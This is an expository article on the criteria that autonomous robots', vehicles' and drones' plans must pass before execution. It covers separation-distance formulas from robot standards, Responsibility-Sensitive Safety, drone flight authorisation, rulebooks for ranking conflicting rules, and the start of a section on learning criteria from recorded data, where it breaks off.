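# Acceptability Criteria for the Plans of Autonomous Systems

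## What it means to judge a plan before it runs

Acceptability criteria are the conditions that an autonomous system's plan must meet before the system may carry it out. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a mobile robot, a self-driving car or a planetary rover, that works out its own next moves. It does this with a *planner*, which may be hand-written code or a trained neural network. Either kind can propose something that the machine should not do, so a second component, the *checker*, tests each plan against the criteria and accepts or rejects it.

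Suppose a driverless warehouse vehicle has to cross 12 m of aisle within 10 s, while a person nearby may walk in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. The planner offers three crossings, at steady speeds of 2, 1.5 and 1 m/s. Ignoring acceleration, they take 6, 8 and 12 s, so the slowest misses the deadline. The 1.5 m/s crossing has the advantage of a shorter stopping distance. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the vehicle needs almost twice as much room to stop from 2 m/s. But the 1.5 m/s crossing also keeps the vehicle in the aisle for two more seconds. The person can walk 9.6 m in 6 s and 12.8 m in 8 s, so someone who starts 11 m from the vehicle's path can reach it during the slower crossing but not during the faster one. Which crossing is acceptable depends on where the person stands and on the required clearance, which somebody has to set before the checker can judge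 either plan.

### Plans, commands and the place of the check

*Methods and Apparatus to Generate Acceptability Criteria for Autonomous Systems Plans* (Leon, Turek et al., 2019), a patent application for Intel, defines a plan as a sequence of control actions that accomplishes a set task, with definite starting conditions and a definite goal. A command is a single, immediate control action, such as a target joint angle, velocity, acceleration or torque. For the warehouse vehicle, "go at 1.5 m/s now" is a command, while the whole 12 m crossing, from its start to its stop at the far side, is a plan.

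Acceptability criteria are the conditions a plan or command must fulfil to count as valid for execution, so that it meets both the goals of the task and the safety restrictions of the domain. They include safety limits, such as torque limits, maximum force and minimum distance to obstacles, but also task requirements, such as distance to the target, goal tolerance and a maximum time of, for example, 10 s.

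Engineers commonly describe a robot's control as a perceive-plan-act loop, in which the robot reads its sensors, chooses a command, executes it, and repeats until the task is finished. In the ordinary loop that Leon and colleagues draw, the controller accepts every command it generates. Their design adds a checker between planning and acting. Before each command is executed, the checker evaluates a set of rules against the current state of the robot, the task and the surroundings, and only accepted commands reach the motors.

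A machine that operates among people may well need to check both individual commands and the whole plan. Checking one command at a time has the considerable advantage of using fresh sensor readings, but it can miss faults that arise only from the sequence. Every command in the 1 m/s crossing is harmless, yet the plan fails because it takes 12 s. Checking the whole plan catches this, but it requires predicting where the vehicle and the person will be several seconds later.

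### Four questions about one plan

Someone who calls a plan "fine" may mean that the machine can execute it, that it reaches the goal, that it is safe, or that it is good enough, for example in time or energy. Researchers in automated planning have exact definitions for the first two. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) gives the textbook definitions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which change the state of the world. A plan with actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ starts in state *s*₀, and applying each action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ produces the next state, *s*ᵢ₊₁. The plan is *executable* if the preconditions of every *a*ᵢ hold in *s*ᵢ. The resulting sequence of states is the plan's *trace*. A plan is *valid* if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state *s*ₙ.

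Three actions are enough to distinguish the two. A package and a truck with its driver aboard are at place 1, and the goal is to get the package to place 0. Loading requires the package and truck to be in the same place, and unloading requires the package to be in the truck.

- Load, drive, unload: every precondition holds and the package ends at place 0. The plan is valid.
- Drive, load, unload: after the first action the truck is at place 0 and the package is still at place 1, so loading is impossible. The plan is not executable.
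- Load, unload, drive: every precondition holds, but the truck arrives empty. The plan is executable and not valid.

"Valid" in this sense is narrower than "valid for execution" in the patent application. It does not cover what happens on the way, so a valid delivery plan could take the truck through a yard full of people.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, a method for training small language models to plan for robots, define safety separately. Their planning problem contains a goal *G* and a set of safety constraints *C*. For an executable plan τ with states *s*₀ to *s*_T, they write

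Goal(τ) ⇔ *s*_T ⊨ *G*

Safe(τ) ⇔ (*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T) ⊨ *C*

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The goal concerns the last state alone, while safety concerns the entire trace. In one of their tasks a robot must tighten two nuts, and a constraint requires nut 1 to come first. A plan that tightens them in the reverse order can still finish with both nuts tight. Nobody could find the fault by inspecting the finished work.

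They also kept a constraint in their data only if it rejected a plan that had succeeded without it and still allowed some other plan. This is a sensible test for criteria in general, because a useful criterion has to reject some plans and leave the machine at least one it may run.

Their verifier checks, in a fixed order, whether the output can be read as a plan, whether each action's preconditions hold, whether the trace satisfies the safety constraints, and whether the plan reaches the goal. The first failed check determines the label, which gives five possible outcomes including success. Executability has to come before safety, because without it there is no complete trace to examine. Xu and colleagues chose to check safety before the goal because they regard a safety violation as worse than a safe plan that falls short. The diagnosis can be incomplete, because a plan that both violates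 a safety constraint and misses the goal is labeled only as a safety violation.

The training reward leaves out the fourth question, whether a plan is good enough. All successful plans earn the same reward, whatever their length, because the aim was to get more plans accepted, not to make them more efficient. This choice is defensible because deciding whether a plan is good enough often means comparing it with other plans, and ranking the 2 m/s crossing against the 1.5 m/s crossing is the planner's job. The question becomes the checker's job once somebody sets a threshold, such as the deadline in the warehouse.

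*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the answers differ in practice for 23 language models acting as robot planners. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or by closing it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. The researchers wrote each danger as a condition on an action, so that a program would always give the same plan the same verdict, and they did not show these conditions to the models.

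On 1,044 of the harder tasks, five models reached the goal more than 90% of the time. Between 48% and 81% of the plans that reached the goal were safe, depending on the model. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on more than 28%. Across all 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was very close to the rate of reaching the goal multiplied by the rate of avoiding danger, as one would expect if the two abilities were largely separate.

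Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date. The models also had to infer the rules, which is harder than following written ones. The checking program was given the rules and caught every dangerous plan, but only because the researchers defined "dangerous" by those same rules. It would have passed any plan that was dangerous in a way the rules didn't cover.

### The other "acceptance criteria"

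Leon and colleagues write "acceptability criteria" in their title and often "acceptance criteria" in their text. Safety engineers use the second phrase for criteria about residual risk, the risk that remains in the whole system after every safeguard. In its standard 21448 for road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. One of its examples is a rate drawn from traffic statistics, one accident in a given number of kilometres, which a single plan can neither meet nor miss. To argue that a vehicle meets the criterion, the manufacturer sets a *validation target*, for instance no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given number of hours.

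The robotaxi company Waymo applies criteria of this sort when it decides whether to put a new version of its driving system on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve. One compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a benchmark derived from human drivers. The criterion for obeying traffic rules is also partly statistical, because it compares the rate of events per mile, or of success per encounter, with a target. A release could therefore pass even if the car sometimes breaks a rule, whereas a checker that applied the same rule to each plan would reject every plan that broke it. Favarò and colleagues want both aggregate measures and judgements of single events, and regard the choice between them as a false one.

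Acceptability criteria for plans are easy to confuse with risk acceptance criteria because the terms are so similar. *Risk criteria* (2017), an article from the risk-management company DNV, lists "acceptability criteria", "risk acceptance criteria" and "tolerability limits" as almost interchangeable names for risk criteria. For railways, the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk acceptance criteria* defines risk acceptance criteria as the terms of reference for assessing whether a specific risk is acceptable.

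The distinction is not sharp either. ISO allows an acceptance criterion to consist of physical parameters that mark a behaviour as hazardous, and a minimum distance to a pedestrian seems to qualify. ISO also uses the term *driving policy* for the strategy and rules that define a vehicle's acceptable actions, which comes closer to a criterion for plans. The practical test is whether a single action can violate the criterion. One crossing of the aisle can violate a minimum distance to the person, but violating a limit on injuries per year takes a long record of crossings.

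### Limits in hardware, firmware and software

Robots had limits long before anyone checked their plans, and Leon and colleagues classify these limits by their location in the machine. A manufacturer can build a limit into the hardware by mechanically restricting an actuator's torque or a joint's angle. The robot cannot exceed this limit without breaking, so no component has to detect violations. However, the limit cannot change with the situation. If the warehouse vehicle's gearing allows at most 2 m/s, it permits all three crossings, whether the aisle is empty or crowded.

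Firmware, the low-level code inside the machine's controllers, can keep the values from internal sensors, such as joint encoders and current meters, within a set range. When a value leaves the range, the firmware cuts the current, and the robot needs a reset and a verification before it works again. Engineers can change this range more easily than a gearbox, but it does not adjust to the situation. A firmware cap at 1.5 m/s would rule out the fast crossing every time, even when the person stands 11 m away and only the fast crossing is sure to end before they can reach the path.

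A software check runs before each command and can use external sensors and predict what the command will do. It is the only one of the three kinds of limit that can take account of the person. Leon and colleagues complain that engineers usually tune such rules by hand for each task, that the rules do not adapt to the current state, and that a violation stops the robot and forces a restart. They propose to learn the rules from data produced by working robots. Patent applicants have a reason to criticize existing practice, and the complaint about adaptation is too broad, since a hand-written rule to keep 2 m from any person already responds to the current state if a sensor supplies the person's position. It is harder to dismiss their other concern, that a hand-tuned set of rules may leave out an important limit or restrict the machine more than it should.

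The more flexible limits are less dependable. The mechanical stop needs no sensor or processor, whereas the software check needs both, as well as a sound prediction. This is a reason to keep the lower-level limits in place under a checker. If the checker passes a plan it should have refused (a *false acceptance*), the speed cap still limits how hard the vehicle can hit someone.

### How long the check may take

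Checking a plan is often much easier than finding one. The checker steps once through the *n* states of a plan with *n* symbolic actions, while the planner may have to search a space that grows exponentially with the number of objects and the length of the plan, as Xu and colleagues note. The advantage shrinks when people are nearby, because the checker must then account for every place a person could reach at each moment.

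A plan can be checked more thoroughly when the machine does not have to move soon. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so operators cannot steer a rover such as NASA's Perseverance in real time. They send instructions ahead of time and can spend hours simulating and correcting them, and the rover can usually wait where it stands. A car at 30 m/s covers 3 m in a tenth of a second, and stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous, so its software must check a plan within a fraction of a second and without human help. Engineers can shorten the check by looking less far ahead or by replacing detailed simulation with simple worst-case bounds, but such bounds tend to cause *false rejections*, refusals of plans that should have passed.

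The warehouse vehicle falls between the rover and the car. If it approaches at 2 m/s while the person walks straight towards it, the gap closes at 3.6 m/s and shrinks by 1.8 m during a half-second check. If the vehicle waits at the edge of the aisle during the check, the gap shrinks by only 0.8 m, but the check takes half a second of the 10 s. The fast crossing leaves 4 s for checking and the slower one leaves 2 s. A verdict that arrives later is useless for that plan, so the vehicle must treat a missing answer as a refusal. If it is waiting at the edge of the aisle, it can stay there, but once it is moving it needs a *fallback plan*, one that has already passed the check and brings the vehicle to a safe state.

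## Deciding what a plan must satisfy

Engineers can set the criteria for a plan in a fixed order. They first state the operational domain (the conditions they design the system for) and list the hazards that can arise there. They then turn each hazard into a constraint with a threshold, such as the clearance that the warehouse vehicle must keep from the person. Finally, they add legal duties, the goals of the task, and preferences among the plans that remain.

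For the warehouse, the domain might be a level, dry floor, a top speed of 2 m/s, loads light enough for the vehicle to brake at 1 m/s², and adults who walk at up to 1.6 m/s. Later calculations use each of these conditions. A wet floor or a running child is outside the domain, so either the site's operators prevent them or the engineers assume weaker braking and faster pedestrians.

The hazards also depend on the site. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, a study of robots that fasten parts to aircraft fuselages beside human workers, treats risk assessment as specific to each installation, although the same risks recur across installations. A major risk is that the robot hits a person, and the matching constraint is that the robot must not touch a person while it is moving. The constraint covers only a moving robot because no criterion for the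 robot's plans can prevent somebody from walking into a stationary one.

### One hazard through STPA

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to turn such a hazard into a list of constraints. They name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagram which component or person controls which. For each control action, they ask how it could cause the hazard. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time, or continue it too long or stop it too soon. The warehouse hazard yields four constraints, where *S* is the separation the vehicle needs to stop in time.

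| Fault in the control action | Example in the aisle | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The vehicle does not brake although a person is near its path | At every point of the plan, the vehicle must be able to start braking |
| Given when unsafe | The vehicle sets off with a person too close | No motion unless the separation is at least *S* |
| Wrong time | The vehicle brakes only after the person has come too close | Braking must begin before the separation falls below *S* |
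| Wrong duration | The vehicle releases its brakes while the person is still there | A stopped vehicle stays stopped until the separation is at least *S* again |

The analysts then ask why each fault might occur. The vehicle may brake late because a rack hides the person, the software is slow, the floor is slippery, or the person speeds up. Some of these causes become parameters of *S*, while the rack requires a separate constraint. STPA also reveals constraints that conflict. If the analysts list "the vehicle blocks an emergency route" as a hazard too, stopping in the middle of the aisle becomes an unsafe action. STPA does not supply the value of *S*, and it offers little protection against a hazard that nobody thought of at the start.

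### Deriving the required separation

Suppose the vehicle moves at speed *v*, needs a reaction time *T* before its brakes act, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. During the reaction it travels *vT*. Braking takes *v/a* seconds and another *v*²/(2*a*) metres. In the worst case, the person walks straight towards the vehicle at speed *u* during the whole of that time. The required separation is therefore

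*S* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *u*(*T* + *v/a*)

With *T* = 0.3 s, *a* = 1 m/s² and *u* = 1.6 m/s, the three crossings need these separations:

| Speed | Vehicle, reacting | Vehicle, braking | Person walking | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 2 m | 3.68 m | 6.28 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.125 m | 2.88 m | 4.455 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 2.08 m | 2.88 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of every total, because the vehicle takes a long time to stop and the person keeps coming closer in the meantime. Better brakes therefore reduce both the distance the vehicle travels while stopping and the distance the person walks in that time. If the vehicle could brake at 2 m/s², the fast crossing would need only 3.68 m. If a wet floor halved the braking to 0.5 m/s², the crossing would need 11.48 m, and a checker that kept using 6.28 m would pass plans it should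 refuse.

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does for a robot arm, and turn the current separation into a speed limit. Solving the equation above for *v* gives

*v*_max = √(*u*² + (*aT*)² + 2*aS*) − *aT* − *u*

With the person 5 m away, the maximum speed is about 1.66 m/s, which rules out the fast crossing and permits the other two. To cover 12 m within the 10 s deadline, the vehicle must travel at 1.2 m/s or more, and at 1.2 m/s the person must be at least 3.48 m away. If the person is closer, no crossing at a steady speed meets both criteria and the vehicle has to wait.

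### The formula in the robot standards

Safety engineers used a simpler version long before robots shared a floor with people. The standard ISO 13855 gives the distance between a light curtain (a row of beams that stops a machine when somebody breaks one) and the danger behind it as *S* = *K·T* + *C*. As *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains, *K* is 1,600 mm/s for a walking body (the same speed as in the warehouse example) and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm, and *T* is the total stopping time. The term *C* allows for how far a body part can get in before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects of *d* mm, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) mm, so a 30 mm curtain must stand another 128 mm away. A press or a bolted-down arm stays behind its curtain, but a humanoid robot can walk towards the person, and its speed then adds to theirs.

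ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for people and robots that share a workspace, includes the machine's motion. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its protective separation distance:

*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

The first three terms are the person's change of position, the robot's travel during its reaction time and its travel while stopping. *C* is again the intrusion distance, and *Z*_d and *Z*_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Engineers may compute the first term continuously from the person's measured speed or use the constant 1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time). With *C* and both uncertainties at zero, the formula reproduces the warehouse figures exactly, so 6.28 m is a minimum, and engineers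 must add margins to it for a real installation. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the robot's own position error as negligible because it is typically 0.1 mm. That assumption is reasonable for an arm with a fixed base, but not for a vehicle that estimates its position as it drives.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), in which a small arm works beside a person, shows how much the required separation depends on the person's assumed speed. The researchers assumed 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the workspace, and allowed 0.23 s for reaction and stopping together. The person's motion therefore adds 0.18 m to the separation, whereas the usual 1.6 m/s would add 0.37 m. Margins for intrusion and uncertainty add 0.12 m, a large share of the total of roughly a third of a metre. The researchers then reported how long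 the robot spent below the required separation. That figure helps with tuning a controller, but a checker that uses the separation as a limit would reject any plan that falls below it, even briefly.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, and incorporated the technical specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and locates the separation formulas in Annex L of Part 2, which is normative, so anyone who claims compliance has to follow it. The paper also reports that Part 1 now excludes applications with mobile platforms. The builder of the warehouse vehicle therefore cannot simply cite ISO 10218 and has to consult ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. The catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 as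 due for revision, with a new draft under way.

According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), ISO 3691-4 requires brakes that can stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. At 2 m/s the warehouse vehicle needs 2.6 m to stop, so a scanner with a range of 3 m would meet this requirement. But if a person 3 m away is walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, they meet in less than a second, while the vehicle is still moving at about 1.4 m/s. Someone who stands still is safe under either criterion. Whether the extra 3.68 m is necessary depends on whether people in that warehouse keep walking towards an approaching truck, which the formula cannot show.

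### What a vehicle may assume about others

A self-driving car could never use a public road if its engineers always assumed the worst of everyone else. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, a car can do nothing to make sure that its neighbours won't hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore sets out what a car must do in order never to cause an accident. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care in tort law, the duty to act with reasonable care towards people one could harm, and turns one reading of that duty into formulas.

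The simplest case is a car following another in a single lane. The front car may brake suddenly at up to *a*_max,brake. The rear car may go on accelerating at up to *a*_accel for its response time *ρ*, after which it brakes at no less than *a*_min,brake. If the rear and front speeds are *v*_r and *v*_f, the safe distance is

*d*_min = [ *v*_r*ρ* + ½*a*_accel*ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρa*_accel)²/(2*a*_min,brake) − *v*_f²/(2*a*_max,brake) ]₊

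where [*x*]₊ means *x* or zero, whichever is larger. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance and the last is the front car's. Whenever the gap falls below *d*_min, the rear car must make the "proper response" of braking as described until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this is enough. The rear car sets off from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too small, the definition leaves just enough room for the proper response to work, so every dangerous spell ends without a collision.

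Suppose two warehouse vehicles travel in line at 2 m/s. The rear one reacts in 0.3 s without accelerating, then brakes at 1 m/s². If the front one brakes at no more than 2 m/s², the safe distance is 1.6 m. If the engineers put no limit on the front vehicle's braking, its stopping distance drops to zero and the safe distance grows to 2.6 m, the same as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a choice between soundness and usefulness. A high value for the front car's maximum braking covers more of what could happen but makes driving extremely defensive, and an infinite value would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values.

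The difference from the robot standards is clearest when two parties approach each other. In the RSS formula for opposite directions, both react and brake. If the warehouse vehicle at 2 m/s meets another vehicle coming at 1.6 m/s, and neither accelerates during a 0.3 s reaction time before braking at 1 m/s², they need 4.36 m between them. For a person approaching at the same 1.6 m/s, the robot formula requires 6.28 m, because only the machine has to stop. This seems right for a workplace, where the person may be looking the other way, but it would be hard to apply on a narrow two-way road.

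*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the longitudinal distances suffice for both same-direction and oncoming traffic if the assumptions hold. The proofs do not show whether the assumptions hold, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) openly acknowledges this limit. Its single-lane scenario excludes a comet falling on the road, because nobody would hold the car responsible, and likewise excludes a reckless cut-in. It also acknowledges that the proper responses can be harsh on passengers and increase fuel consumption. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the conservative distances to the allowance for further movement during the response time and to the cautious braking values.

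The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving has to make about other road users in given scenarios, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions or prescribe RSS or any other model. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls such assumptions "reasonable and foreseeable" and holds that a society balances safety and usefulness by setting them. If so, a value that suits one city's drivers may be too cautious or too risky for another's, and an engineer who moves a system to a new place has to revisit it.

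### Drone flights and other legal duties

Some laws come much closer to a criterion for plans than "reasonable care", which needed much interpretation before a machine could check it. Under the European Union's Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, drone operators must get an authorisation before each flight in designated airspace known as U-space. The operator sends a certified service provider a flight plan that includes the drone's path in three dimensions and time, its endurance and what it will do if it loses its control link. The provider checks that the request is complete and that the flight does not cross any already authorised flight in space and time, taking account of airspace restrictions. It then accepts or refuses the plan.

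When two drones have plans that need the same airspace, flights for special operations, such as police or rescue work, take priority. Among flights of equal priority, the earlier request takes precedence. A plan that was acceptable at nine o'clock may therefore be unacceptable five minutes later, although nothing about the drone has changed. The same would be true of two warehouse vehicles with plans that need the same aisle.

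An acceptance also states how far the drone may deviate from its plan. This tolerance needs to be wide enough that a gust of wind does not put a flight in breach, but narrow enough that the check for crossing paths remains useful. Because circumstances can change after approval, the provider must keep comparing authorised flights with new restrictions and with information on crewed aircraft, and change or withdraw an authorisation if necessary.

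The law is one of several sources for the rules a car's plan must satisfy. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws its rules from traffic law, local culture and customer expectations. It puts keeping clear of pedestrians, obeying the speed limit and reaching the goal in one list, which is convenient, but two of the entries will eventually conflict.

### When criteria conflict

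*Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from disaster relief. After an earthquake, a software agent plans for a team that has to run a hospital, which needs water, and build a shelter for survivors. One rule requires the team to stop distributing water once somebody detects contamination. Another forbids the team to stop distributing it soon after building a shelter. If contamination is detected just after the shelter is finished, the team must break one of the rules, and stopping the water could also keep it from running the hospital. Some earlier planning methods treat every rule as unbreakable and return no plan when they cannot resolve a conflict. Shams and colleagues let the agent break a rule and weigh the violation against the goals it would otherwise miss.

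The three common ways of settling such conflicts can give three different answers for the same aisle. Suppose the closest distance between vehicle and person during a crossing is 4 m. The 2 m/s crossing then falls short of its required separation by 2.28 m and the 1.5 m/s crossing by 0.455 m. The 1 m/s crossing keeps enough distance but finishes 2 s late.

- *Hard limits.* If the separation and the deadline are both absolute, the checker refuses all three plans. The vehicle waits, or the planner looks for something better. In this case it could find it, because any steady speed from 1.2 to about 1.36 m/s meets both limits.
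- *Weights.* If every missing metre and every second of delay costs one point, the crossings score 2.28, 0.455 and 2, and the 1.5 m/s crossing wins although it is too close to the person. The slow crossing wins only if a metre costs more than about 4.4 times as much as a second.
- *Ranks.* If separation ranks above punctuality, the 1 m/s crossing wins whatever the delay.

Weights are easy to specify but hard to justify, because nobody can say how many seconds of delay should equal a metre of separation, and a weight that gives the right answer in one aisle may give the wrong one in a longer aisle. Ranking the rules avoids this conversion. But a strict ranking treats a separation one centimetre too small as worse than an hour's delay, so engineers still need a sensible threshold below which a shortfall counts as meeting the higher-ranked rule.

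Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, formalize ranking in a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule *r* assigns an outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. They choose scores that still distinguish better outcomes from worse ones when a violation is unavoidable. A speed-limit rule that scores 1 for any excess gives the same score whether or not the car slows down after exceeding the limit, so they suggest scoring the time spent above it. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, which makes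 a planner brake even when it is too late to avoid the impact.

Rulebooks may leave some pairs of rules unranked. In one example, an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a little or a lot. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. The rulebook therefore puts stopping last but doesn't determine whether squeezing past is better than crossing the boundary by a little. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane is ranked above clearance, and crosses the boundary by a little if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues would like national regulation, based on public discussion, to set such priorities, and developers to set the rest.

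Weights fit into the same framework. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the usual weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank, and a strict ranking as the case in which every rule has a different rank. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers ranked classes that contain several rules. If two trajectories both violate rules in the same top class, the one with the smaller worst score is better.

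Some rankings are morally contestable. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming car in the opposite lane. They rank avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding any others, so the car stays in its lane. That choice is plausible, but applied strictly, the same ranking would make the car choose a severe collision caused by someone else over a slight one that it caused itself, which the public probably would not accept.

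Censi and colleagues deliberately designed rulebooks so that they never reject every plan, because a car in trouble still has to do something, even if every option is terrible. This is a drawback for a checker, since even the best of three bad crossings should be rejected when the vehicle could wait. A sensible approach is to require a violation score of zero on the top rules as long as a safe fallback plan exists, and to use the ranking to choose among accepted plans and in emergencies when no plan can pass.

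In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues divide the work in much this way for an uncrewed aircraft. Its normal plans obey the Rules of the Air, the legal rules for pilots. The system uses the ethical ranking only if no normal plan is available or the current one isn't working. A route planner then supplies new plans, each with a list of the concerns it risks violating. The system chooses the plan whose gravest violation ranks lowest, and breaks ties by choosing the plan with the fewest violations. Unlike in a rulebook, the degree of a violation doesn't count.

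In the paper's main example, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Damage to the aircraft has rank 1, hitting airport equipment 2, hitting people on the ground 3, and hitting a crewed aircraft 4, the most serious. Turning left risks ranks 1 and 2, turning right 1 and 3, and going straight on 4, so the aircraft turns left into the runway lights. The program listing reverses the numbering, from 4 for the aircraft's own damage down to 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. If a programmer combined those numbers with the rule in the text, the best plan would be to go straight on into the crewed aircraft. The mistake appears to be only typographical, since the program reportedly turned left, but it shows why somebody should test a ranking on cases with obvious answers.

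### Asking the people who plan for a living

Many plans can satisfy the same safety limits and legal duties, and experienced planners often have unwritten preferences among them. In *Acquiring Criteria for Plan Quality Control* (1995), Drabble, Gil and Tate considered this problem for military transport, where planners move forces and materials by air and sea before a set date. Planning programs of the time could find a plan that reached the goal, but human experts could also tell a good plan from an ordinary one. When asked for alternatives, the experts offered substantially different plans, each with its own trade-off.

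Drabble and colleagues noted that the experts' criteria depended heavily on the situation. A deadline made some criteria more important, and new considerations added others. The criteria also involved complex trade-offs that the programs usually did not represent. A fixed questionnaire would therefore miss part of what experts know. Instead, they connected a planning program, O-Plan, to another program, EXPECT, which evaluated O-Plan's plans. Experts could correct how EXPECT evaluated a plan or add a missing factor.

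For each plan, EXPECT reported on airports, seaports, the date all forces would have arrived, the support staff required and the lines of communication. In the example, one of the four plans finished last but needed few staff. Another needed the most staff but finished early and had better ports, and the other two were roughly equivalent. The program left the choice to the commander. The work is an extended abstract about a prototype, and it includes no trial showing that experts gave better criteria this way than in an interview. The approach is still attractive because people often notice a missing criterion only when they see a plan that violates it. The warehouse manager, for example, may not think to mention that vehicles shouldn't stop in front of the loading dock until a plan has one stopping there.

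### Criteria that are missing or too strict

A missing criterion produces no rejections, so engineers have to look for signs of it among the plans that passed. Suppose a rack hides the side aisle, and a person could step out 3 m from the vehicle's path. The checker passes the 2 m/s crossing because nobody is in view. When someone does step out, the recorded separation drops at once from "nobody in view" to 3 m, less than half of what the vehicle needs, although every earlier moment met the criteria. A jump like this in a log or simulation is a sign of a missing criterion. RSS covers this case with its rule to be careful where visibility is limited, and the speed formula gives a limit of about 1.04 m/s for passing a corner with 3 m of view.

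Near misses, staff complaints, manual stops and disagreements between reviewers are evidence of the same kind. *Validation of safety requirements*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, advises developers to involve a range of stakeholders, because they may differ on what is safe enough. It also advises them to illustrate the specified behaviour in simulation. A forklift driver who watches the simulated vehicle pass the rack at full speed will probably object sooner than someone who reads the list of criteria.

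Over-strict criteria are easier to notice because the machine keeps stopping. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute unnecessary halts to the common assumption that a person moves at constant speed, and they add the person's measured acceleration to the prediction. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a related problem: when engineers fix a robot's speed for the most restrictive collision possible at a workstation, every work cycle takes longer, even with nobody near. In the warehouse, a requirement of 6.28 m at all speeds would rule out the 1 m/s crossing with the person 5 m away, although 2.88 m is enough. A high rejection rate may also mean that the planner is proposing bad plans. Engineers can tell which is the case by checking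 what harm each of a sample of rejected plans could have done, or by fitting the threshold to recorded behaviour.

Loosening a criterion usually makes safety depend on something new. Himmelsbach and colleagues observe that ordinary monitoring systems treat an approaching delivery vehicle as a person, so a robot arm slows down for it. They propose a shorter separation distance for nonhuman objects and use thermal cameras to distinguish them from people. If a camera mistook a person for a machine, the robot would apply the shorter distance to that person. Clothing weakens the heat signal, and the cameras they tested detected people at up to 4 m, less than the warehouse vehicle needs at either of its two higher speeds.

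## Learning criteria from recorded behaviour

Fitting a threshold to recorded behaviour requires a rule that is already written except for one number. In their application for Intel, filed in June 2019, Leon and colleagues propose using neural networks to produce the whole rule, a process they call rule distillation.

Intel received US patent 11,921,473 for the design on 5 March 2024, according to two listings of one inventor's patents, Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* and Trea's *Javier S. Turek*. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new, non-obvious and described well enough for a skilled person to build it, but they rarely ask to see it working. The application reports no experiment, dataset or accuracy figure, so readers can judge the design only by working through its parts.

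### What a training record contains

Each record in the Intel design has the form

*D* = { *E*, *T*, (*c*₁, *s*₁), …, (*c*_N, *s*_N), *y* }

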